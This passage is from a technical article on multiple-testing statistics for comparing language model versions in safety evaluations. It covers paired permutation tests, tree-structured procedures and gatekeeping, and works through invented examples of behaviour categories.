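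Kübler and colleagues report a comparison of real models in which the result depends on the choice of statistic. They tested a language model against a compressed version of it on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The pooled p-value was 0.21, but the maximum statistic gave 0.014 and Fisher's method 0.013. On one benchmark, 17 answers had changed from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right, but this imbalance was obscured in the pooled test by more than a thousand other changes. They suggest flagging a model if any of the three tests rejects at α, which guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 3α, or 15% when α is 0.05. Running each test at 0.05/3 = 0.0167 restores the 5% limit, and this model would still be flagged, though the evidence comes from only 21 changed answers.

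Another advantage of pooling is that dividing a behaviour into two sub-behaviours does not affect the pooled result. Any of the other four statistics can change, so an evaluator who uses one of them has to fix the list of behaviours within each block as firmly as the blocks themselves.

### Dependence between behaviours

Fisher's method is risky when behaviours share prompts or a judge, because their p-values then tend to rise and fall together. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) warns that ignoring dependence often severely distorts the method's error rate. In the extreme case, where six tests always gave the same p-value, Fisher's method would reject at the 0.05 level whenever that p-value was below 0.173, so it would raise a false alarm 17% of the time. Six copies of a p-value of 0.058 would give a combined p-value of 0.0007.

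Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, calculated the correction needed when p-values may depend on each other. Fisher's method is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the p-values, and multiplying that mean by e, about 2.72, gives a p-value that is valid under any dependence. For block A the result is 0.16, so the evidence from Fisher's method disappears.

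Bonferroni needs no such adjustment. With six independent tests and α = 0.05, the exact threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.0085 and Bonferroni's is 0.0083, so Bonferroni is only slightly stricter than necessary. If the six tests were copies of one another, the exact threshold would be 0.05, and Bonferroni would be far too strict.

The Simes method and the related Cauchy method, which averages transformed p-values, offer a compromise. *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024) reports that both are valid for independent p-values and for many kinds of dependence, whereas the harmonic mean needs a correction. Both methods are useful for finding one strong result among several, but they cannot combine weak results into strong evidence. If all six p-values are 0.058, for example, both return 0.058.

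### Statistics for whole distributions

Bowers and colleagues address cancellation with a statistic that is sensitive to any difference between two distributions, including a difference in spread. They give each participant six scores, among them the raw outcome, its rank and its average distance from the other outcomes in the same block, and combine the scores into one test. Opposite effects that leave the average unchanged still spread out the outcomes, which increases the distances between them.

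This helps less when a judge marks each answer only as a pass or a failure, because the failure rate then fully describes the distribution of results for one behaviour. Graded scores contain more information. On a benchmark with scores between 0 and 1, Kübler and colleagues compared a model with a heavily compressed version of it. Testing the full scores gave a p-value of 0.00001, while converting each score to a pass or failure first gave 0.042.

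A statistic that detects every difference also detects improvements. Suppose the evaluator squares the z of each block and adds the four squares, so that opposite changes cannot cancel. If block B improves from 60 failures to 12 and the other blocks do not change, the sum is 33 on four degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about one in a million even though the model has only become safer. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) goes further and compares the distributions of the texts to detect whether a provider has compressed, watermarked, fine-tuned or replaced a model. This is useful for checking whether an earlier evaluation still applies, but a rejection does not support a claim of harm.

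### Swapping labels within a prompt

The pooled z-test treats the two models' answers as independent samples, although both models usually answer the same prompts. A paired test compares their answers prompt by prompt, which also makes clear where the randomness in an evaluation comes from.

Suppose that on prompt i the old model fails with probability pᵢ and the new one with probability qᵢ, and that the evaluator samples the two answers independently. If the two versions do not differ on this prompt, then pᵢ = qᵢ, so the probability that only the new model fails, qᵢ(1 − pᵢ), equals the probability that only the old model fails, pᵢ(1 − qᵢ). Swapping the labels "old" and "new" on the two answers therefore gives a result that was just as likely. If the versions do not differ on any prompt and all the answers are independent, this holds for every combination of swaps across the suite. The p-value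 is the share of all combinations that give a statistic at least as large as the observed one. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022), in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, describe this as a test of whether knowing which system produced a result gives any information about the result.

When the statistic is a count of failures, swapping the two models' results has no effect on prompts where both fail or both pass. Only the prompts where exactly one model fails, called *flips*, matter. Under the null hypothesis, either model is equally likely to be the one that fails on each flip, so the calculation is the same as for tosses of a fair coin. This is the exact one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947).

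The result for block A depends on how many prompts both models failed on. If both failed on five, the new model alone failed on 103 and the old model alone on 55. The probability of 103 or more heads in 158 fair tosses is about 0.00008, close to the unpaired result. If both failed on 40, the new model alone failed on 68 and the old model alone on 20, and the p-value is about one in seven million. The totals are 108 and 60 in both cases, so others can't run the stronger, paired test if an evaluator publishes only the totals.

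Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping items that rarely flip, since they cost money and add no evidence. They found that 5,604 of 12,032 questions in one benchmark never flipped over ten runs of the original model. Dropping such items is sensible for detecting small losses of accuracy, but risky for safety, because the requests the original model never answers may be the ones where a new failure would matter most.

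Swapping also works with other statistics. For the maximum statistic, the evaluator recalculates all six z-values after each combination of swaps and records the largest. If a judge scores one answer on several behaviours, the evaluator swaps all of that answer's scores together, which preserves their correlation without requiring her to estimate it. There are too many combinations to try them all, so she draws m at random, counts the number k that match or exceed the observed statistic, and uses (k + 1)/(m + 1) as the p-value. With 100 draws, the p-value cannot be below 1/101, or about 0.0099, so it can never pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0021 for 24 behaviours. For sums of whole-number scores, an exact algorithm by Zmigrod and colleagues handles 10,000 items in about a tenth of a second.

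The null hypothesis that the two versions don't differ on any prompt is stricter than the one the evaluator cares about, which is that the new model is no worse. This causes little trouble for failure counts. If the new model is better on some prompts and the same on the rest, each prompt where the two versions' results differ has at most a 50% chance of counting against it, so the test remains valid. If the new model is better on some prompts and worse on others, with equal averages, the coin-toss calculation overstates the variance of the difference in failures by the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² on average, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two versions' failure probabilities on prompt i. This makes the test cautious in a large suite.

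### What the swapping test requires

The answers have to be independent given the prompts. The evaluator should start each one in a fresh session and should not give both models the same random seed, which could link their answers. Kübler and colleagues advise that an evaluator who samples several answers per prompt average them and swap the averages. If she swapped the answers individually, repeating a nearly deterministic run would make the p-value as small as she liked without adding any evidence. If the samples are independent, she can also shuffle the individual answers to a prompt between the two models. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses this method to compare a model's answers to an original and an altered prompt.

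The model's answers also have to be sampled randomly. If the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the counts of 108 and 60 would not vary by chance on this set of prompts. A p-value could then only concern a wider population of prompts, and these prompts would have to be a random sample from it.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and setting it to zero does not quite produce this situation. When Kübler and colleagues reran one model at temperature zero, sometimes on different hardware or software, rounding errors flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores. But in an identical rerun, nearly all the flips were in one mathematics benchmark, and four of the six benchmarks had none. Such noise depends on how the computer groups requests and is a poor substitute for independent sampling. Potraghloo and colleagues used McNemar's test with a model that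 always picked the most likely next token, so the swapping argument does not justify their p-values. However, when they reran the original models with the prompts in a different order, the net change never exceeded 2.75 points, far below the 18.4-point rise they reported for one model. Random sampling gave a consistent result for that model.

The evaluator should hide from the judge which version produced each answer. Otherwise, a bias against the new version could lead the judge to score identical answers differently, and the test would detect that bias. The same judge should score both sets of answers together, in random order. Even a blinded judge may react to differences in style, since AI judges tend to favour longer or more confident answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives. In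 the expert-reduction study, the AI judge put the rise at 18.4 points, while two people who did not know which version they were reading put it at 13.6, so the deterioration was real but the AI judge had apparently exaggerated it.

In the policy trials that Bowers and colleagues analysed, a lottery decided which participants received the programme. If the programme had no effect, each participant would have had the same outcome either way, so the researchers can recalculate the statistic for every assignment the lottery could have produced. This guarantees a valid test at every node of the tree, even if the participants resemble one another. In a model comparison, both versions answer every prompt, so there is no lottery. The guarantee comes instead from independent sampling and blind judging, which the evaluator has to arrange and document.

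The guarantee covers these two versions on these prompts, and claims about other prompts need further assumptions. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), which measures how harmless fine-tuning in several languages affects safety, uses exact McNemar tests for each language and training run. It states that its pooled intervals account for the sampling of prompts but not for variation between training runs. A developer who repeated the fine-tuning could therefore get a model whose results fall outside those intervals, even if every test was valid.

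## Tree procedures that control the family-wise error rate

Once the evaluator has a valid p-value for the suite, each block and each behaviour, she has to choose a significance level for every test. The invented suite's tree has 29 nodes: the root, four blocks and 24 behaviours. Testing each of them at 0.05 would bring back the false alarms that she built the tree to prevent. Tree procedures use stricter levels lower down, so that the chance of rejecting any true null in the tree is at most 0.05. Most of these procedures get this guarantee from closed testing.

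### Closed testing

Suppose an evaluation covers three behaviours: weapons advice, deceiving the user and fraud. H₁, H₂ and H₃ are the respective null hypotheses that each behaviour did not get worse. Combining them gives four intersection hypotheses: H₁₂, H₁₃ and H₂₃ for the pairs, and H₁₂₃ for all three. To claim that weapons advice got worse, the evaluator has to reject H₁ and all the intersection hypotheses that include it, which are H₁₂, H₁₃ and H₁₂₃. She tests each one at the full level of 0.05.

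This gives strong control because every false alarm requires rejecting the same true hypothesis. Suppose that only deception got worse, so H₁ and H₃ are true. Then H₁₃ is also true, and the evaluator cannot reject H₁ or H₃ without rejecting it. Her test of H₁₃ has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. The argument works for any number of behaviours, whichever nulls are true, because the intersection of all the true nulls is itself true.

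The drawback is the number of tests, because n behaviours give 2ⁿ − 1 hypotheses, which is 7 for three behaviours and 16,777,215 for 24. Goeman and Solari point out that the analyst can start with the largest group and skip every hypothesis that depends on a rejection she failed to get. This can avoid a large share of the tests, but in the worst case she still has to run them all.

Holm's procedure is a shortcut for closed testing when the evaluator tests every group with the Bonferroni method, which rejects a group's null if the smallest p-value in the group is at most 0.05 divided by the group's size. Suppose the p-values for weapons advice, deception and fraud are 0.010, 0.020 and 0.080. No group has more than three members, and 0.010 is below 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so the evaluator rejects the null for every group that includes weapons advice. The groups that include deception but not weapons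 advice have at most two members, and 0.020 is below 0.05/2 = 0.025, so she rejects those nulls too. Only fraud by itself remains, and she does not reject its null because 0.080 is above 0.05. These three comparisons use Holm's thresholds and give the same result as testing all seven groups.

With other tests, closed testing can reject the null for a group without rejecting it for any single member. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2012) calls such rejections non-consonant and bases a method of exploratory analysis on them. Block A shows this pattern, with overwhelming evidence for the six behaviours together and weak evidence for each. Holm's procedure cannot report such a rejection because it tests only single behaviours.

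### Meinshausen's procedure

Meinshausen found a way to report findings about groups without testing millions of them. In *Hierarchical testing of variable importance* (2008) he dealt with regressions in which many variables are highly correlated. The data may then show that a group of variables affects the outcome without showing which of them does. His procedure starts with all the variables together and tries to trace any effect to smaller groups, or even to single variables. For a safety suite it has three steps:

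1. Test the root at level α.
2. After rejecting a node, test each of its children at level α multiplied by the child's share of all the behaviours in the suite.
3. Stop on any branch where a test fails to reject, and continue on the others.

In the invented suite, each block has 6 of the 24 behaviours, so its level is 0.05 × 6/24 = 0.0125. The level for a single behaviour is 0.05/24 ≈ 0.0021, the same as Bonferroni's.

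The proof that the error rate stays at or below α uses the topmost true nulls, which are those with no other true null above them. If only weapons advice got worse, for example, these are the nulls for blocks B, C and D and for the other five behaviours in block A. The evaluator works from the top down, so she can reject a true null lower in the tree only after rejecting the topmost true null above it. A false alarm anywhere in the tree therefore requires a false alarm at a topmost true null. The chance of that is at most the sum of the topmost true nulls' levels. None of these nulls lies above another, so their levels are shares of α that do not overlap and add up to at most α. In the example the sum is 3 × 0.0125 + 5 × 0.0021 = 0.048.

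*Multiple testing along a tree* (Ehm, Kornmeier and Heinrich, 2010) proves this for any tree in which the levels of a node's children add up to no more than the node's own level, so the shares don't have to be equal. An evaluator who worries most about weapons advice could give it 0.005 of block A's 0.0125 and the other five behaviours 0.0015 each, as long as she decides this before the run.

The proof requires only a valid p-value at each node. The tests can depend on one another in any way, because the probability of at least one false rejection is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities. The proof also doesn't need *conditional validity*, which means that a true null's p-value stays valid given the earlier rejections that led to its test. The tree in the example lacks this property because the block tests reuse the answers that went into the root test. If nothing got worse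 but the root test rejects by chance, some block probably contributed much of that chance result. Block A's p-value will then be at or below 0.0125 about 9% of the time, instead of 1.25%, if the answers are independent. But when nothing got worse, the root test rejects only 5% of the time, so both happen in about 0.4% of evaluations. Requiring the root test to reject first can only reduce the chance of falsely rejecting a block. Procedures that test every layer of the tree at the full α lack this protection against failures of conditional validity.

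The proof requires blocks that do not overlap, but an evaluator might want to put one behaviour in two blocks, such as one for cybercrime and one for requests with a realistic context. *Efficient multiple testing for large structured problems* (Meijer, 2015) extends Meinshausen's method to such structures, in which a hypothesis can have more than one parent.

### The result for the invented suite

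| Null hypothesis | p-value | Level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the suite got worse | 0.016 | 0.05 | Reject |
| Nothing in block A got worse | 0.00006 | 0.0125 | Reject |
| Nothing in block B got worse (C and D are the same) | 0.5 | 0.0125 | Do not reject |
| Weapons advice did not get worse (the other five in block A are the same) | 0.058 | 0.0021 | Do not reject |
| One of the 18 behaviours in blocks B, C and D did not get worse | 0.5 | None | Do not test |

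The evaluator can claim that at least one of the six behaviours in block A got worse, but she must add that she cannot tell which from the data. She cannot claim that weapons advice got worse, even though it is in the block and its failures rose from 10 to 18. She also cannot claim that all six got worse, or that blocks B, C and D are unchanged. Her colleagues still learn where to look, and running more prompts on the six behaviours in block A would be a sensible next step.

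She should report a p-value that accounts for the whole procedure. Goeman and Solari define the adjusted p-value of a hypothesis as the smallest α at which the procedure would reject it. Block A's own test rejects if α is at least about 0.00025, which is four times its unrounded p-value, but the root test rejects only if α is at least 0.016. Block A's adjusted p-value is therefore 0.016, which understates the evidence in block A because the root result is weaker.

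The evaluator can avoid this by leaving out the root. Ehm and colleagues note that their proof also covers several separate trees, as long as the levels at their tops add up to at most α. With four trees, one for each block, each block still has a level of 0.0125 and each behaviour 0.0021. Block A's adjusted p-value falls to 0.00025, and improvements in one block can no longer stop her from testing another. The root is worth keeping only if she wants to be able to claim that something in the suite got worse when no single block shows it.

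Closed testing would have supported a stronger claim about block A. Suppose the evaluator had planned in advance to use it, with a pooled test for every group of behaviours. To reject the null for five of the behaviours in block A, she also has to reject it for every larger group that includes them. The hardest of these to reject adds the 18 unchanged behaviours from the other blocks. The new model then has 270 failures and the old one 230, each out of 4,600, which gives a p-value of 0.033. She can therefore reject the null for any five of the six behaviours. Since every set of five includes at least one that got worse, she can conclude that at least two of the six did. For groups of four, the hardest comparison is 252 failures against 220, with a p-value of 0.065, so she cannot claim that at least three got worse. A few calculations can replace the 16.8 million tests here because the numbers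 in this suite are so even, but real data would need a more general shortcut.

Even closed testing cannot reject the null hypothesis for any individual behaviour here, because its last step tests that hypothesis alone at 0.05, and the p-value is 0.058.

### The sequential rejection principle

Meinshausen's procedure and Holm's both relax some levels after a rejection, and an evaluator may want to design a scheme of her own that does the same. Goeman and Solari's sequential rejection principle tells her what to check. At each step she has a set R of hypotheses that she has already rejected, and this set determines the level α_H(R) for every remaining hypothesis H. She rejects whatever passes, updates the levels and repeats until nothing new passes. The procedure controls the FWER strongly if it meets two conditions:

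- *Monotonicity*: rejecting more hypotheses never makes the level for a remaining one stricter. If S contains everything in R, then α_H(R) ≤ α_H(S) for every H outside S.
- The *single-step condition*: if she has rejected all the false nulls and none of the true ones, the chance that the next step rejects a true null is at most α.

The single-step condition covers only one situation, which Goeman and Solari call the critical case, and monotonicity extends the protection to all the others. Suppose the data would lead the evaluator to reject no true null in the critical case. At the start she has rejected nothing, so by monotonicity the levels for the true nulls are no looser than in the critical case, and she rejects no true null. After the first step she has therefore rejected only false nulls, so the same reasoning applies to the second step and every later one. A false alarm can happen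 only if she would reject a true null in the critical case, and the chance of that is at most α.

An evaluator can easily violate monotonicity by accident. Suppose she has two blocks, each with one follow-up hypothesis about a particular behaviour. She tests each block at 0.001. If she rejects only one, she tests its follow-up at 0.049, and if she rejects both, she tests each follow-up at 0.025. This plan violates monotonicity because a follow-up's level drops from 0.049 to 0.025 when the other block is also rejected, even though the levels in use never add up to more than 0.05. Goeman and Solari construct a case in which both blocks got worse, neither follow-up behaviour did, and each block is rejected alone just when its own follow-up has a small p-value by chance. The first step then selects the follow-up most likely to give a false alarm, and the FWER is 9.8%. They call their example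 "highly artificial", but an evaluator who cannot rule out such dependence should not rely on the plan.

The principle also shows where Meinshausen's levels are stricter than necessary. After rejecting the null for one behaviour, the evaluator can divide α by the 23 behaviours that remain instead of 24, just as Holm improves on Bonferroni. The tree structure allows another improvement. If she was right to reject the null for block A, at least one of its six behaviours got worse, so at most five of the single nulls can be true. Ehm and colleagues show that she can therefore test each of the six at 0.0125/5 = 0.0025 from the start. They also find that little further improvement is possible in general for trees in which every node has the same number of children. The change makes no difference for weapons advice, where she would still need 27 failures because 26 would give a p-value of 0.0026,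 just above the new level.

### The inheritance procedure

Meinshausen's original procedure does not reuse the α assigned to a behaviour after the evaluator rejects that behaviour's null. *The Inheritance Procedure* (Goeman and Finos, 2012) passes it on to other hypotheses. *A Tutorial on the Inheritance Procedure for Multiple Testing of Tree-structured Hypotheses* (Kuerban, 2013) describes α as wealth that each rejected hypothesis leaves to its heirs. The root starts with all of it. A rejected node's α goes to its children in proportion to the number of behaviours under each. If a rejected behaviour has no children, its α goes to the siblings that the evaluator has not yet rejected. If there are none, the α moves up the tree and across to the nearest branch with hypotheses left to test.

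Suppose weapons advice had a p-value of 0.0004, while the other behaviours in block A still had p-values of 0.058. The evaluator would reject the null for weapons advice at 0.0021, and the level for each of the other five would rise to 0.0125/5 = 0.0025. If she could reject those too, the level would rise with each rejection, reaching 0.0125 for the last behaviour. After all six rejections, the procedure would split block A's 0.0125 equally among blocks B, C and D, raising the level for each from 0.0125 to 0.0167.

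These procedures can reuse α only from hypotheses they reject. *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling* (2026), which uses a tree of hypotheses to find the groups that benefit from a treatment, describes the idea as "we pay only for our failures; successes are free". In the invented suite, the evaluator cannot reuse the 0.0125 she allocated to each of blocks B, C and D, or the α she allocated to the six behaviours in block A. The inheritance procedure therefore makes the same rejections as Meinshausen's. Graphical methods let the analyst choose other routes for the α from a rejected hypothesis, for example from the most important claim to the next.

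A tree procedure cannot use the same α in two places at once. Suppose an evaluator applies Holm's procedure to the four blocks and then tests the behaviours in each block she rejects. After rejecting block A, she would test the other three blocks at 0.05/3 each, which uses the entire 0.05, and the behaviours in block A would need another 0.0125. Ehm and colleagues allow Holm's procedure at each split, but only if the analyst goes further down after rejecting all the siblings. In the invented suite, she would have to stop at the blocks because she does not reject B, C or D.

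### When a tree beats Holm

A basic tree procedure never identifies a behaviour that Bonferroni would miss, because both test single behaviours at a level of 0.0021 and the tree must first reject the hypotheses for the blocks containing that behaviour. But the tree also allows claims about whole blocks. Whether this justifies the extra requirement depends on how the deterioration is distributed across behaviours.

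The table compares two cases. In the first, the true failure rates of all six behaviours in block A rise from 5% to 9%. In the second, only the failure rate for weapons advice rises, from 5% to 15%. In both cases, all other rates stay at 5% and the answers are independent.

| Procedure | Six behaviours rise: chance of a finding in block A | Weapons advice alone rises: chance of naming it |
|---|---|---|
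| Holm on 24 behaviours | 46% | 68% |
| Tree with pooled tests at the root and the blocks | 68% | At most 23% |
| Four separate trees with pooled block tests | 95% | At most 31% |
| Four separate trees with two tests per block | At least 91% | At least 60% |

When failures rise on all six behaviours, Holm's procedure has only about a 10% chance of detecting each increase, so it often finds none. A pooled test of the block nearly always detects the change. When failures rise only on weapons advice, the other five behaviours dilute the evidence in the block test, and the other 23 in the suite dilute it at the root. For example, if weapons advice went from 10 failures to 30 and nothing else changed, its own p-value would be 0.0004 and Holm's procedure would detect the increase. But the pooled p-value would be 0.041 for block A and 0.18 for the suite, so the tree procedure would stop at the root.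 This is a serious weakness, because a safety team must not miss a threefold rise in weapons advice.

A block test based on the smallest p-value detects a single large rise better than pooling does, but Guo, Renaux and colleagues (2020), in *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing*, warn that a hierarchy is useless if its group test only takes the maximum of the single tests. In the invented suite, a block test that multiplies the smallest of six p-values by six and compares the result with 0.0125 rejects only if some behaviour has a p-value below 0.0021, and Bonferroni would identify that behaviour without the hierarchy.

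The method in the last row of the table avoids both problems by dividing each block's level between two tests. The evaluator rejects the null for a block if either its pooled p-value or six times its smallest p-value is at most 0.00625. The two halves add up to 0.0125, so the guarantee still holds. In each case she loses a few points of power compared with the better method for that case, but the loss is worth accepting when she doesn't know which kind of deterioration to expect.

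Simulations of regression data show the same trade-off. *A Sequential Rejection Testing Method for High-Dimensional Regression with Correlated Variables* (Mandozzi and Bühlmann, 2016) compares Bonferroni, Holm, a tree procedure in Meinshausen's style and the inheritance procedure. With blocks of correlated variables, Holm's procedure correctly identified 5.62 single variables on average, and the inheritance procedure identified 5.55. But the inheritance procedure made 8.18 correct findings in total, because it also found groups that contained a relevant variable. The tree procedure without inheritance made 8.11, so nearly all the gain came from the tree. Inheritance can help only after the analyst has rejected the null for at least one single variable.

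Their results also show that the error rate can exceed its nominal limit when the p-values are not valid. Their method first screens out most of the variables, and the p-values are reliable only if the screening keeps all the relevant ones. In one setting with high correlations, where this was hard to guarantee, the simpler tree procedure made at least one false finding in 7 of 100 runs and the inheritance procedure in 13, although both had a nominal limit of 5%. The inheritance procedure probably did worse because it passes on α, so a false rejection also releases α for further tests.

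Findings about groups are most useful when the groups are small. *Hierarchical inference for genome-wide association studies* (Renaux, Buzdugan and colleagues, 2019) describes how stronger signals lead to smaller groups in genetic studies, which may test a million variants in a few thousand people. When Mandozzi and Bühlmann applied their methods to a real biological dataset with 195 variables, the only group they found had 165 members, too many to narrow the search much. This is not a problem for an evaluator with blocks of six, but it might be for one who groups 80 behaviours under a heading such as "misuse".

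A wide tree can lead to fewer detections than a procedure that doesn't use one, even when the effects are spread out. In the simulations of the Detroit Promise Program by Bowers and colleagues, the inheritance procedure detected an average of only 0.04 groups of students per simulation, fewer than the Hommel adjustment detected without a tree. The inheritance procedure divides α by the number of groups at the bottom, and each of the 44 groups there had too little data to pass such a strict level. A safety suite with hundreds of behaviours and a few dozen prompts for each would have the same difficulty. The evaluator could still make claims about its blocks, but she should not expect to identify the individual behaviours with a tree.

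## Gatekeeping: ordering claims by importance

A tree groups behaviours by what they have in common, but an evaluator certifying a model as safe may care more about how serious each behaviour is. Certifying safety on biological weapons matters far more than certifying it on flattery. *Gatekeeping* orders the claims by importance. The evaluator tests a later family of hypotheses only if she has rejected specified hypotheses in an earlier one. This restriction lets her test the most important claims at a much less strict significance level than 0.05 divided by the number of behaviours.

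Drug trials commonly work this way. The FDA sorts a trial's endpoints into three families: primary endpoints, which establish whether the drug works; secondary endpoints, which may support additional claims; and exploratory endpoints. A company formally tests the secondary endpoints only after showing an effect on the primary ones, and the limit on false alarms covers both families together. Exploratory endpoints need no correction because they generally do not support conclusions.

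### Testing claims in a fixed sequence

The simplest version of gatekeeping is the *fixed-sequence test*. The evaluator lists her claims in order before the run, tests each at the full level of 0.05, and stops at the first null she fails to reject.

An evaluator who tests claims in a fixed sequence needs no multiple-testing correction, because she can reach later true nulls only by rejecting the first true null. Her chance of making any false claim is therefore at most 5%, however long the list is and however the tests depend on one another. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learn then Test* that the family-wise error rate (FWER) equals the chance of rejecting that first true null. A fixed sequence can therefore use the whole 5%, while Bonferroni usually leaves much of it unused.

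They apply the method to settings of machine-learning models, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object. The null hypothesis for each setting is that its error rate exceeds a limit, so rejecting the null certifies the setting. In their experiments, fixed-sequence testing had much more power than Bonferroni. An evaluator could choose the threshold of a filter for harmful requests in the same way. She would start with the strictest of, say, 20 thresholds, because it is the most likely to pass, and loosen the filter until a test fails. Each test would use a significance level of 0.05, compared with 0.0025 under Bonferroni.

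### An example with seven claims of safety

Suppose an evaluator wants to certify seven categories of behaviour before a release, three critical and four less important. The null hypothesis for each category is that its failure rate is at or above a limit.

| Critical behaviour | p-value | Lesser behaviour | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons advice | 0.004 | Leaking private data | 0.001 |
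| Help with cyberattacks | 0.03 | False medical claims | 0.006 |
| Deceiving its overseers | 0.20 | Insults | 0.02 |
| | | Flattery | 0.30 |

If she tests the behaviours in this fixed order, with the critical ones first, she certifies the model on biological weapons and cyberattacks. She then stops at deceiving its overseers, because the p-value of 0.20 is above 0.05. She can make no claim about private data, which comes later in the sequence, although it has the smallest p-value of the seven.

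A *serial gatekeeper* lets the evaluator test the lesser family only after she has rejected every null in the critical one. It suits a headline claim that all the critical behaviours are below their limits. To make that claim, she tests each critical behaviour at 0.05. Here one fails, so she can make no claims, even about the two that passed. If the third p-value had been 0.04, all three would have passed, and she could have applied Holm's procedure to the lesser family at the full 0.05. She would then have certified private data, medical claims and insults as well, for a total of six claims.

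A *parallel gatekeeper* needs only one rejection in the critical family before the evaluator can test the lesser family. She tests each critical behaviour at the Bonferroni level of 0.05/3 = 0.0167, and only biological weapons passes. She can then reuse that test's 0.0167 for the lesser family, where Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.0167/4 = 0.0042 and the next with 0.0167/3 = 0.0056. Private data passes with a p-value of 0.001, but medical claims narrowly misses with 0.006, so she can make one critical claim and one lesser one.

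She can pass only 0.0167 to the lesser behaviours because the other two critical nulls may be true, and she has already accepted a 0.0167 chance of wrongly rejecting each. For the same reason, an ordinary Holm procedure on the critical family would leave no α for them, so she cannot use one. The FDA mentions a truncated Holm procedure as an alternative, which relaxes the thresholds less and saves some α for the next family.

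Dmitrienko, Tamhane and Wiens set out a general theory of such procedures in 2008, covering more than two families.

### Passing α along arrows

In 2009 Bretz, Maurer, Brannath and Posch showed how to draw many of these procedures as graphs. Each hypothesis is a node with a starting level, and the levels add up to 0.05. Arrows connect the nodes, and each arrow has a weight giving the share of α that moves along it after a rejection. The weights on the arrows leaving a node add up to at most 1. The evaluator then follows four steps:

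1. Reject any hypothesis i whose p-value is at or below its current level αᵢ.
2. Pass its α along its arrows, so that the level of each remaining hypothesis j rises from αⱼ to αⱼ + αᵢgᵢⱼ, where gᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from i to j.
3. Remove i and reconnect the arrows that ran through it. The new weight from k to j is (gₖⱼ + gₖᵢgᵢⱼ)/(1 − gₖᵢgᵢₖ).
4. Repeat until no remaining p-value is at or below its level.

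In the third step, the product in the numerator adds the old route from k to j through i. The denominator redistributes the α that would have gone from k to i and straight back. If several hypotheses qualify for rejection at once, the evaluator can reject them in any order and get the same result. The levels never fall after a rejection and never add up to more than 0.05, so the method meets both conditions of the sequential rejection principle.

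To draw the parallel gatekeeper, she starts each critical behaviour at 0.0167, with an arrow of weight 1/4 to each lesser behaviour. The lesser behaviours start at zero, with arrows of weight 1/3 to one another. Rejecting the null for biological weapons raises the level of each lesser behaviour to 0.0042. Private data then passes and sends 0.0014 to each of the other three, which brings them to 0.0056, the same threshold as before. The arrows between those three now have weight (1/3 + 1/9)/(1 − 1/9) = 1/2, because each behaviour has two neighbours left.

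Redrawing the arrows changes the result. Suppose each critical behaviour still starts at 0.0167, but when the model passes on one, its α goes to the next critical behaviour, and only the last one's α goes to the lesser family. The model passes on biological weapons, which raises the level for cyberattacks to 0.0333, so it passes there too, with a p-value of 0.03. The level for deceiving its overseers then rises to the full 0.05, but the model still fails. This *fallback procedure* certifies the same two behaviours as the fixed sequence, but it is less fragile because it can continue after a failure. If the p-values had been 0.06 for biological weapons and 0.01 for cyberattacks, the fixed sequence would have stopped at once, whereas the fallback procedure would have certified the model on cyberattacks at 0.0167.

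| Procedure | Critical behaviours certified | Lesser behaviours certified |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | None |
| Serial gatekeeper, all critical tests at 0.05 | None | None |
| Parallel Bonferroni gatekeeper, then Holm | Biological weapons | Private data |
| Fallback through the critical behaviours | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | None |
| Holm on all seven, no order | Biological weapons | Private data, medical claims |

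Holm's procedure, which doesn't rank claims by importance, certifies the most behaviours, but only one of them is critical. An evaluator who cares most about critical behaviours would do better with the fixed sequence or the fallback procedure.

### Why the order suits claims of safety

Certifying a model on private data and insults would not justify releasing it if it might help with biological weapons, and a long list of lesser certificates could distract readers from the one that is missing. A fixed sequence ends the list at the first failed test, so a developer cannot make up for failing on a critical behaviour by passing many easier tests. Like a drug company, the developer also benefits from a favourable result, and the FDA designed its rules to limit false favourable conclusions.

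The main objection to this order is that the most serious behaviours are often the hardest to certify, because testing their stricter limits takes many more prompts. If the evaluator puts a claim with a 0.01% limit first and runs only a few thousand prompts, she will certify nothing. Cancer researchers have a similar problem. According to the FDA, some trials use time until the disease progresses as the primary endpoint and survival as a secondary one, because an effect on progression is easier to show.

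For a safety evaluation, it is usually better to run more prompts on the critical behaviours. Even then, the evaluator should check how likely a safe model is to pass all the critical tests. If there are three independent tests, each with 80% power, a safe model passes all three only 51% of the time. With 90% power for each, this rises to 73%.

The evaluator can also put the same behaviour on the list twice. The FDA lets a company test whether a drug is non-inferior to an older one and then, without correcting for multiple testing, whether it is better. An evaluator could first certify all three critical behaviours at a 1% limit and then test biological weapons again at a 0.1% limit, testing every claim at 0.05.

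Each claim can be tested at the full 0.05 only if the claims are tested in sequence, each after the previous one has been certified. Suppose that after certifying the 1% limit for biological weapons, an evaluator tests both the 0.1% limit for biological weapons and the 1% limit for cyberattacks at 0.05, regardless of each other's results. If both nulls are true and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. To keep it at or below 5%, she has to test one claim only after certifying the other, or split the 0.05 between them.

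### Why it can hide harms

The same order can be dangerous when the evaluator is looking for harm. In an FDA example, the first endpoint in a sequence has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has 0.001. The second result does not count as significant, although it would under a Bonferroni correction for two tests. In a drug trial, the company loses a claim. But if a safety evaluation gave the same p-values, with the first test for worse weapons advice and the second for more deception, the evaluator would have strong evidence of more deception and could not report it as a finding. A developer could exploit this by putting first a behaviour it expects to stay the same.

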